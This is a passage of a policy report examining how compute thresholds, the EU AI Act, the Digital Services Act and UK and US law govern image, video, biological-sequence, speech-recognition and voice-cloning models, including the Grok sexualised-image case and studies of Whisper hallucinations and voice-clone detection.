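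Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, with the aim of identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their study is outside advice, not the Commission's position. Heim is one of its four writers, so it adds little independent support to his earlier paper. It acknowledges the weakening link between compute and capability more openly than that paper does, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to improve the model's reasoning after pretraining.

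As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Reasons to raise it include regulators' limited staff and the possibility that society adapts to capabilities that once seemed dangerous.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. The July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change it.

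This dispute is about language models, but its outcome could matter most for video generators. Only two models on Epoch's mid-2025 list have estimates above 10^26, and both are language models (xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, Sora and Veo would probably fall below it. The EU would then not presume systemic risk for any stand-alone model outside language, unless a newer video generator was trained with enough compute to exceed the threshold.

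Erben and colleagues also discuss a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. Epoch estimates Grok-3's training compute at 4.6 × 10^26, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 in 2025 and would have risen several-fold a year since. To stay above it, video developers would have to increase their training compute as fast as language developers. Under either proposal, regulators would release video generators from these duties without having considered video, though there might be good reasons to release them.

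### Harm far below any line

People who do harm with image and voice models often need almost no compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. For the image generator in the Commission's annex, 1% of pretraining compute is about 10^21 FLOP, or some 600 H100-hours, which would cost around $1,200. Adapting a generator to produce sexual pictures of a particular person could take much less. Cloning a voice may require no training, because services such as ElevenLabs take a short sample of the voice as input.

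Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pretraining compute, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. The one outlier was Swift, a small robotics model, which needed about twice as much compute for fine-tuning as for pretraining. They also cite estimates that work done after pretraining can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times would.

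More compute also stops increasing the harm quite early. Once a fake voice can convince a worried parent on a poor phone line, further realism adds little, and the damage depends on whom the caller targets, how many calls he makes and whether the bank stops the transfer. A chatbot that helps with a weapon is different, because a more capable model might supply a step that a weaker one couldn't.

Lowering the thresholds wouldn't solve this. A threshold of 10^21 FLOP would cover anyone who spent about $1,100 on computing to train a model, including students and hobbyists, and would still miss a fraudster who uses an existing service.

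Defenders of thresholds reply that they aren't intended for harms of this kind. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, compute thresholds identify general-purpose models that might cause harm on a very large scale, while rules on particular uses address bias in hiring, education and public services. Copyright and privacy duties apply to every general-purpose model whatever its size, and criminal law and liability for damage don't depend on compute. They write that most rules for AI should not depend on training compute.

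That is a good answer for the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, where the duties concern catastrophic or systemic risk. It works less well for the Commission's 10^23 threshold, which helps decide which models count as general-purpose, and so which developers must provide a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. Heim and Koessler say those duties should not depend on compute. The answer also assumes that the other rules are in place. For a voice cloner they largely are, since fraud is a crime everywhere, but they apply to the caller more than to the company that built the tool.

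### A separate line for biological models

The United States once had a separate compute threshold for one kind of specialised model. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences. The concern was that such a model might help someone design a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

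Companies above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make the model do harm. The order didn't require any developer to withhold a model. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, so the two thresholds could change.

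The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because these models need much less compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that specialised biological tools use about a hundred times less than general-purpose models. A model that predicts the shape of a protein has one kind of input and one kind of output, and doesn't have to learn grammar, history or programming. *AI's Never Just One Thing* similarly argues that ChatGPT could in principle write out a protein's structure as text, but that it is easier and cheaper to train a separate model that works in a suitable format. How well such a model performs depends more on the right data and a good formulation of the problem than on compute. OpenFold3, an open copy of Google's AlphaFold3, comes within a standard deviation of the original on benchmarks.

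A few models crossed the threshold while the order was in force. Heim and Koessler wrote that one model was estimated to exceed it by July 2024. They don't name the model, but it was probably xTrimoPGLM, a protein model with 100 billion parameters from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University. An American start-up, EvolutionaryScale, then reported 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest version of its protein model, ESM3, about ten times the threshold. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 followed in February 2025. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the formula for language models gives 6 × 40 × 10^9 × 9.3 × 10^12, or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

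President Trump had revoked the order by then. He did so on his first day in office, in January 2025, ending the reporting duties for both kinds of model. California, New York and Illinois later wrote their own laws, which kept the 10^26 threshold but left out the separate one for biological models. Evo 2 would need roughly 45 times more training compute to reach the states' threshold.

Whether this is a serious loss depends on how well the threshold worked, and Heim and Koessler were unsure about that even while it existed. They doubt that a threshold makes sense for specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape of proteins, because researchers have little evidence on how capability grows with compute and because a great many laboratories could afford to cross any useful threshold. They think one could make sense for large sequence models such as ESM3, which learn from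 huge numbers of sequences and can serve many purposes, though the evidence on scaling is thin there too.

The order's wording had a further weakness. A developer could have trained a model on data that was less than half biological sequences, and the 10^26 threshold would then have applied instead.

The Arc Institute left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data so that the model would be poor at designing them. That choice probably matters more to safety than the amount of compute used, but it barely changed the FLOP count. Since the model's parameters are public, someone else could try to train it further on the missing genomes, using only a small part of the original compute. Under a reporting duty at 10^23 FLOP, the government would have learned that Evo 2 existed and how its developer had tested it, but the duty would not have covered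 anyone who modified it afterwards.

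## Who oversees image and video generators?

Most rules on image and video generators do not depend on training compute. They apply to the companies that offer a generator as a service, the platforms where its pictures spread, and the people who misuse it. The strictest rule is an EU ban, applicable since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. EU legislators added it after users of the social network X made millions of sexualised pictures with Grok, X's built-in chatbot.

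### The Grok images

Shortly before Christmas 2025, X gave users a button for altering any picture on the platform with Grok, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Some used it to undress people in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the surge in such images to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. X did not restrict the feature until 8 January.

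Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder, which cites work by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group's own estimate, reported in Ta Nea's *Στο στόχαστρο της Κομισιόν η πλατφόρμα Χ του Ιλον Μασκ* (2026), is about 3 million in less than two weeks, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. This estimate is higher at least partly because it also counts men and children. The group classed about 65% of Grok's images as sexualised, which implies a total of some 4.6 million.

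"Sexualised" is a broader category than most laws use, since it includes people in bikinis and underwear as well as nudity. Whether each of the 23,000 images meets the legal definition of child sexual abuse material likewise depends on what it shows, although some writers use that term for all of them.

X first limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. Later, under pressure from European regulators, it announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user wrote that those people had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

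Grok's developer, then called xAI and now SpaceXAI, had a safety team of two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the last quarter of that year. Vergnolle also cites unproven accusations that the company trained Grok on child abuse images and left out standard guardrails.

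### The investigations of X

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year and reduce them, and must assess a new feature before launch if it could critically change those risks. X had 112 million monthly EU users when the Commission designated it as one of these platforms in 2023.

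According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok and submitted the special report due before launch. The Commission also widened an older inquiry to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. X's €120 million fine in December 2025 concerned other matters, such as its paid verification badges.

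Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". X could argue that Grok is a separate service that the reports need not cover. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that the reports must cover it either way. Her argument seems sound for the version of Grok that answers users inside X, since the pictures appeared as posts on the platform. It is less obvious for the stand-alone Grok app. The Commission had not reached a decision when she wrote on 3 December.

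The British regulator, Ofcom, opened its own case in January under the Online Safety Act. In October, Ofcom reported that it had gathered its evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X moderated it. Ofcom was then deciding whether X had complied with the Act. If it has reasonable grounds to think X did not, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision. SpaceXAI has stopped UK users of the stand-alone Grok service from generating, viewing or sharing pornographic content. Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, temporarily blocking Grok in January.

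Both European cases concern X as a platform. Neither regulator has to decide whether the developer should have released the image model in that condition. The DSA's risk duties would not have applied if the same generator had been offered on its own small website.

### The EU ban and its two routes

When the Grok images appeared, the EU was already revising the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify and delay parts of the Act. National governments and the European Parliament used the revision to add the ban. The Parliament's position in March, set out in its document *Artificial Intelligence Act*, already exempted systems with effective safety measures from the ban. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the final text is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

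The ban has two parts. Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material. It has no exception for consent and applies even if the child is not a real, identifiable person.

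A company that supplies such a system breaks the law in either of two cases:

- Making the material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", with no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse.

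The first route covers "nudification" apps, whose sole purpose is to undress people in photographs. Adding a filter does not make such an app legal. A service that makes intimate images of consenting adults can still operate, but legislators expect it to have a reliable way to collect and prove consent.

The second route covers ordinary generators. Neither route depends on compute or on whether a model is general-purpose, so the ban covers a small model fine-tuned on a home computer under the same rule as the largest commercial one. Under Chapter V, by contrast, a text-to-image model's duties depend on whether it counts as general-purpose.

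Grok as it worked in early January shows how the second route would apply. The edit button made the outcome foreseeable, and users got it repeatedly without having to modify anything. X's only early restriction was a paywall, which does little to stop an abuser who is willing to pay. But the ban does not apply to conduct before December, and it would have covered only some of the images. Recital 12 limits it to exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and expressly excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts are not visible. A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini is therefore outside the ban, although pictures like that helped to cause the scandal.

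The ban is limited partly to withstand legal challenge. Legislators justify its interference with free expression on the grounds that it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, not cartoons. Under Article 5(1b), it also excludes tools that merely brighten an existing intimate picture, but covers tools that make the picture more explicit.

People and companies that use a system break the ban only if they intend to make the prohibited material. The Act also exempts people acting privately from users' duties, so someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbour at home is mainly subject to national criminal law.

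### What counts as a safeguard

Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards for each stage of a system's life. Before release, a developer can remove abusive pictures from the training data or train the model to refuse requests. After release, the developer can filter prompts and outputs, restrict uses, detect abuse and act on complaints. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a note by the law firm William Fry, infers that terms of service alone would not be enough, since usage restrictions are only one of several safeguards listed.

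The law is less clear about how well the safeguards must work, and it sets no acceptable failure rate. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the output. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The difference matters at scale, because filters that stop 99.9% of a million attempts would still let 1,000 pictures through.

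The state of the art is also a weak standard for images because most models in the UniSAFE tests were less safe with images than with text. A provider could match its competitors and still fail often, which is presumably why the recital also requires a demonstrable effect.

A developer that tests whether its model can produce child abuse material may produce some in the process, which is ordinarily a crime. Legislators allowed legitimate testing only where national law recognises a defence, so the same test could be lawful in one member state and legally risky in another.

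### Open-weight models

The ban is harder to apply to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover Article 5, and recital 12 mentions open-source releases, so legislators did not mean to leave them out altogether. But the ban applies to AI systems, so a developer that publishes only a file of parameters could argue that it has released a model rather than a system, and that whoever adds an interface is the system's provider.

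A second difficulty is whether loading an add-on file counts as a "significant technical modification". Hobbyists share these small files, which teach an image model to draw nudity or a particular person, and loading one can take minutes. If this doesn't count, the developer of the base model may be responsible for what the add-ons make possible. If it does, the developer may escape the ban, because the unmodified model did not produce the material.

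The listed safeguards also suit hosted services better than downloadable models. A person running a model at home can switch off a separate output filter. The effects of changes to the training data stay in the downloaded model, though further training can partly undo them. Removing all nudity from the data would be more robust, but it would also prevent nude pictures of invented adults, which the ban permits.

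A hosted service can fix a weakness for everyone at once, but a developer who has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies. Recital 12 partly allows for this by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. Publishing a safer version and withdrawing the old one from the official page could be enough, but the text does not settle this. The Commission's earlier guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025, before the ban existed. It has published draft guidelines on the new provisions, with comments open until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

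### Enforcing the ban

National authorities enforce the ban in most cases. The Commission's AI Office has sole authority over many systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission also supervises AI systems embedded in very large platforms, so Grok on X falls under its supervision on both grounds. Victims and organisations can complain to the authorities or go to court.

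Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification company with €1 million in turnover therefore risks a fine of at most €70,000, which may not deter a business that can reappear under another name.

These apps are a large business even without Grok. Euronews (2026) reports more than 705 million downloads of deepfake pornography apps worldwide. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began to apply, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but the operators had known the date since the summer.

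The Commission has also questioned the companies that bring users to the apps. On 2 December it sent requests for information under the DSA to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they keep nudification apps from spreading. It had asked the two app stores a similar question in October 2025, before the Grok case.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new prohibition when it had not yet enforced the DSA. I think she is right about X, which already had a duty to assess Grok before launch. A decision on that duty would probably do more to change how large platforms behave than another article in the AI Act. But the DSA's systemic-risk duties do not apply to a small nudification site, and there the ban does add something the DSA lacked.

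### Marking and disclosure

Article 50 of the AI Act addresses the risk that people will mistake a generated picture for a real one. It requires providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that it is artificial. This duty does not depend on compute or generality.

The marking requirement in Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market from that date. Providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply, a month later than the Parliament had proposed. Companies need not label content made before August. Article 50(2) also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's material, so software that straightens a photograph need not mark the result.

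Users of these systems have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, meaning generated or altered images, video or audio that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. The duty has applied since August with no grace period. People acting privately are exempt, so a private person who posts a deepfake of a footballer as a joke generally need not disclose it, but an advertising agency that makes one must.

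The voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, finalised on 10 June 2026, sets out ways to comply with Article 50. The Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of national representatives, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance. According to the law firm William Fry, a company that does not sign up to the code must prove compliance by other means and may receive more requests for information. The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of turnover, and the higher of the two applies to large companies.

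Marks that identify AI-generated images are less useful if ordinary handling removes them. The simplest mark is a note in the file's metadata, which is lost in a screenshot because the screenshot is a new file. A well-designed watermark hidden in the pixels can survive cropping and compression, but researchers have removed several types by adding noise to the image and having a second generator redraw it. Some open-source generators add the watermark in a separate software step, which users can delete.

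Article 50 allows for this by requiring marks to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible". Marks are therefore useful mainly for pictures whose makers have no reason to hide their origin. A platform can use them to label millions of ordinary generated images automatically, but it cannot conclude that an unmarked picture is real. Marking would also have done little for the people in the Grok images. Many viewers knew the pictures were fake, since users had asked for them in public, and the humiliation did not depend on anyone being deceived.

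### American and British law on intimate images

The main federal law in the United States is the Take It Down Act of May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic computer-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. The Act does not require developers to stop their models from making the images.

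In England and Wales, sharing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, is a crime even if the image is fake. A 2025 law added offences of creating such an image of an adult or asking someone else to create it, which took effect early in 2026. The creation offence goes further than the American law, which generally doesn't criminalise making an image and keeping it private. In January 2026 the government also announced an offence for companies that supply tools designed to make these images. Like the EU's first route, this offence would depend on a tool's intended purpose, but it would have no equivalent of the EU's second route.

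In September, the British regulator Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. The Online Safety Act applies mainly to search engines, pornography services and services where users share content, so it does not always cover a generator that only returns a picture to the person who asked for it.

### Who has to do what

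The table groups the rules by who must follow them. "Service" means the company that offers a generator to users, whether or not it trained the model.

| Who it binds | Rule | Main duty | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | AI Act, Chapter V | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | A general-purpose model |
| Developer | California's training-data law | Publish documentation of training data | Offering generative AI to Californians |
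| Service | AI Act, Article 5 | Do not supply nudification tools, or generators without adequate safeguards | What the system is for or foreseeably produces |
| Service | AI Act, Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks | Generating synthetic content |
| User, if not acting privately | AI Act, Articles 5 and 50(4) | Do not make the banned material; disclose deepfakes | Purpose and content |
| Any individual | UK and US criminal law | Do not create or share (UK) or publish (US) intimate images without consent | Content and lack of consent |
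| Platform | Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | More than 45 million monthly EU users |
| Platform | UK Online Safety Act | Assess the risk of illegal content and act on it | Hosting users' content |
| Platform | Take It Down Act | Remove images within 48 hours | A valid request |

The developer has the lightest duties unless it also runs the service. If its model is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, no rule in the table requires the developer to test what the model can generate before release, give outside experts access or notify an authority. The business customer that builds a service on the model has to supply the safeguards.

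A developer that runs its own service must have adequate safeguards from the first day, because Article 5 prohibits putting the system on the market without them. William Fry advises such companies to keep a written assessment of whether their system could foreseeably produce banned material and evidence that they tested their safeguards. But nobody has to approve that evidence before launch, and an authority would normally look at it only after a complaint or an incident.

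For harms other than sexual images, developers don't face even this indirect pressure to test. An image generator that readily produces forged identity documents, or fake photographs of a minister accepting a bribe, complies with Article 50 if it marks them as AI-generated. The EU's systemic-risk duties would require a broader assessment, but probably only for a few video generators.

A compulsory test of the model alone might not have prevented the Grok images, because they surged after a new button appeared on a platform where anyone could reply to a woman's photograph with an altered copy. The DSA requires very large platforms, but not smaller ones, to assess that kind of change to a service before launch.

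## Who oversees speech recognition and voice cloning?

The model-level rules that cover image generators mostly do not apply to speech models. The European Commission does not treat a model as general-purpose if it only transcribes speech or only reads text aloud, and the American frontier laws apply only above a compute threshold far higher than such models need. The law therefore mainly regulates how speech models are used. A hospital, court or employer that relies on a transcript is usually responsible if the transcript is wrong. A caller who deceives someone with a cloned voice is usually responsible for the deception, although a few newer American laws can also apply to the company that sells the cloning tool.

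Different evidence matters for speech recognisers and voice cloners, because recognisers do harm when they make mistakes, while cloners do the most harm when they work well.

### How transcripts come to include things nobody said

OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, has an encoder that turns the recording into lists of numbers and a decoder that writes the transcript one piece of a word at a time. The decoder bases each piece on those numbers and on the text so far, and in that respect it works like a small language model. This helps when a speaker mumbles a word, because the rest of the sentence narrows down what it could be. But when the recording contains little speech, as in a long pause, the decoder can carry on from the text alone and produce a fluent sentence that nobody spoke.

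When a speech recognition system invents a sentence that nobody said, researchers call it a hallucination. This is worse than ordinary mishearing because readers can't easily spot it. Someone who reads "orchestra violence" can guess that the speaker said "orchestra violins", but an invented sentence contains no such clue.

Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, looked for the stage at which two other speech recognisers lose the connection to the audio. Skipping the last block of the encoder changed the transcript of nearly every recording, while skipping middle blocks made little difference. They describe a failure at this stage as a precondition for invented text, but not a full explanation. Most of the team works for Smallest AI, a speech technology company.

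### The 2024 study of Whisper

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large outside test for invented text. The test used 13,140 clips, averaging ten seconds, from interviews with a control group and with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

The team ran the clips through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text tends to differ from one run to the next, so they looked for clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said, then checked these by hand. They found invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, since the method misses inventions that were the same both times.

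About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained material the researchers classed as harmful, such as violence, made-up relatives or illnesses, or links to websites. One speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and the transcript added that he had killed a number of people. Invented text appeared in 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Pauses are a likely reason for the difference, because recordings of people with aphasia contained no speech for an average of 41% of their length, compared with 15% for the control group.

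OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, and that December only 12 of the 187 clips still produced invented text. Koenecke and colleagues also ran the clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen the clips because Whisper failed on them, which favoured its competitors. In a follow-up, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, the same team (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did not select audio based on Whisper's failures and still found invented text only in Whisper's output. The follow-up's transcripts date from October 2023, so the conclusion was probably right for the services of that time.

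### What newer tests find

Whisper is not the only speech recognition model that invents text. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on real recordings of earnings calls. All seven invented text, on between 21.4% and 43.8% of the clips. The team picked the clips on which the models disagreed most, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Many of the inventions were short fillers such as "thank you" and "okay", but a language model used as a judge rated more than a quarter of each model's inventions as severe distortions of meaning.

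CrisperWhisper, a modified version of Whisper, had the lowest rate, at 21.4%. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) had reported that the model produced no harmful inventions on the clips from the Koenecke study, so a good result on one set of recordings is evidently a poor guide to results on another.

How often speech recognition models invent text depends heavily on the type of audio. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found that two newer speech models rarely invented text on recordings of parliamentary speeches but did so up to 20% of the time on noisier telephone conversations. Recordings without any speech are more difficult still. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the third version of Whisper's large model wrote text for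 86.88% of such recordings. Adjusting the model's internal signals cut this to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three recent recognisers wrote text for 25% to 29% of noise files, against 4.5% for the paper's own model, on a test set created by that model's developers.

Speech recognition still works less well for people with speech disorders, and attempts to improve it have unpredictable effects. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested models on people with dysarthria, which weakens control of the muscles used in speech. It counted a transcript as a hallucination if it contained more errors than the person had spoken words. Giving Audio Flamingo 3 the speaker's diagnosis cut its hallucination rate from 27.9% to 2.9%, but giving it to a version of Google's Gemma raised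 the rate from 3.9% to 17.5%.

There is less recent evidence on accents. Barański and colleagues used speakers from 27 countries but report results by model, not by accent. In the 2023 transcripts that Mei and colleagues analysed, the share of wrong words was about 5 percentage points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers, after adjusting for aphasia, education, background noise and other factors. The recordings aren't labelled by dialect, so this is a difference by race and only indirectly by accent. Error rates were 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia at all six companies tested.

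Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a speech recognition model invents text. Barański and colleagues found invented text in transcripts where only about 6% of the words were wrong. Their best automatic detector for Whisper's third version caught 58.5% of the transcripts with invented text, and nearly half of its alarms were false. Errors can also spread between models, because developers have trained models such as Distil-Whisper on Whisper's transcripts, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out. A hospital that buys a product built on one of these models has no practical way to trace an error to its source.

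### Transcripts in hospitals, courts and hiring

Mei and colleagues cite an Associated Press investigation that found doctors had used Nabla, a transcription tool built on Whisper, for more than 7 million visits. OpenAI advises against using Whisper in high-risk settings, but that advice does not bind anyone who downloads the model.

In the United States, a 2016 law excludes software for administrative support, and much software for patient records, from the definition of a medical device. A tool that only writes up a consultation therefore generally needs no review by the Food and Drug Administration. Health privacy law controls who may see the recording but doesn't set a standard of accuracy. In England, under guidance the National Health Service issued in 2025, software that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation is probably a medical device. Software that only produces a transcript,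 which a clinician can easily check, probably isn't. In both countries, the clinician who signs the note remains responsible for it.

Consumer protection law can apply to a supplier that exaggerates how well its product works. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold software that summarized hospital patients' conditions. The company had advertised a severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000. The case was based on that figure, so a supplier that publishes no figure is less exposed to this kind of action.

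In American federal courts, the law presumes a transcript correct if the court reporter or another designated person certifies it. That person is responsible, whatever software they used. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, but not systems for purely administrative tasks, which probably include transcribing a hearing.

Different rules apply to transcription software that is part of a high-risk system. If a product transcribes job interviews and scores the candidates, the high-risk duties, including accuracy and human oversight, will apply to the whole product from December 2027. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that using biased transcripts in hiring may also violate the Americans with Disabilities Act, which would make the employer liable.

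The AI Act also requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to give the manufacturer the information it needs, under a written agreement. Components released under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. Whisper is open source, and the Commission doesn't count a model that only transcribes as general-purpose. The maker of the interview software would therefore be responsible for Whisper's errors but have no right to information from OpenAI.

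### Reading emotion from a voice

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, including their voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to companies that supply a system for this purpose and to those that use it.

A call centre therefore can't use software to judge its employees' moods from their pitch and pace. According to the Commission's guidelines, it can analyse its customers this way, but since August 2026 it has had to tell them. From December 2027, such systems will also be subject to the high-risk duties. The ban doesn't cover software that transcribes a call and judges mood from the words alone, because text is not biometric data, so an employer could lawfully monitor much the same thing using transcripts.

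### How a short sample becomes a cloned voice

A developer first trains a speech model on recordings of many people, so that it learns how text turns into sound and how voices differ in pitch, timbre, accent and rhythm. Services usually clone a new voice from a sample without training the model again. In one common design, a separate network turns the sample into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and the model generates speech from those numbers and the text. In another, the model treats the sample as the start of a recording and continues it in the same voice, reading the new text.

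Giving a trained speech model a sample of a voice to imitate is called conditioning. A few seconds of audio can be enough because the model can already generate speech, and the sample only has to indicate which voice to produce. Conditioning does not retrain the model, so a rule triggered by training or fine-tuning would not apply when someone clones a voice this way.

### Can listeners tell?

For their 2025 paper *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service from ElevenLabs, using two recordings of each person. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both had the same speaker. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, the typical listener answered "same" about 80% of the time, compared with 11% for two different people with similar voices.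 Another 300 listeners judged single clips, and identified 60.8% of the clones as artificial and 67.4% of the real voices as human.

Other recent studies differ on how closely voice clones imitate real people. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners labelled clones as human 58% of the time and real voices 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a repeat with a wider mix of voices, the figures were 70% and 72%. They had removed breaths and hesitations from both the real and the artificial recordings, which probably made the task harder. Tang (2026), in *VIPBench*, used recordings of 100 public figures and found weaker imitations. When listeners compared a clone with a real recording of the same person, they thought they were hearing two people 41% of the time.

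Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran a larger test with 1,768 participants and 138 speech systems. Participants identified 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in results from 2021, but their accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. This increased suspicion of real speech could help a politician dismiss an authentic recording.

These laboratory results don't directly measure the danger of a scam. A parent knows a child's voice much better than a paid listener knows a stranger's, but may be frightened and listening on a poor line. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) describes a call to Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer. The tearful caller sounded like his son and claimed to be in jail after a car accident. Schildhorn was about to wire money when his real son called.

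Official figures do not show how common voice-cloning scams are. The US Federal Trade Commission recorded $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostor scams in 2024, but that total covers every kind of impersonation and does not separate out cloned voices. Victims often can't tell whether the voice was a clone, an actor or a recording, and many never report the crime.

### Consent checks and voluntary restraint

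Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a 2025 assessment by the American consumer organisation, found that four of the six companies it examined lacked basic safeguards against cloning someone without permission. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked the customer to tick a box confirming that the speaker had agreed, according to NBC Miami. Resemble AI required live audio, but the testers got round this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript had the best check of the six. It asked for a recording of the speaker reading a specific consent statement, although someone could fake this with a clone made on another service.

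According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, the review was small, relied partly on what the companies said about themselves, and did not get replies from all of them. The tick-box finding doesn't depend on those replies, because anyone with an account could see it. The companies may have changed their checks since.

OpenAI took a more cautious approach with Voice Engine, a model that can copy a voice from a 15-second sample. When it announced the model in March 2024, it gave access only to a small group of partners, who had to obtain the speaker's consent and tell audiences that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also urged banks to stop verifying customers by voice. A year later it still had not made the model generally available. It has since offered custom voices to approved business customers, who must supply a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement.

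OpenAI's restraint probably limited its own exposure more than it limited cloning. Barrington and colleagues note that ElevenLabs offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. Regulators can still copy a voluntary limit, and OpenAI's consent recording shows that a large developer considers a check like Descript's workable.

### The law on cloned voices

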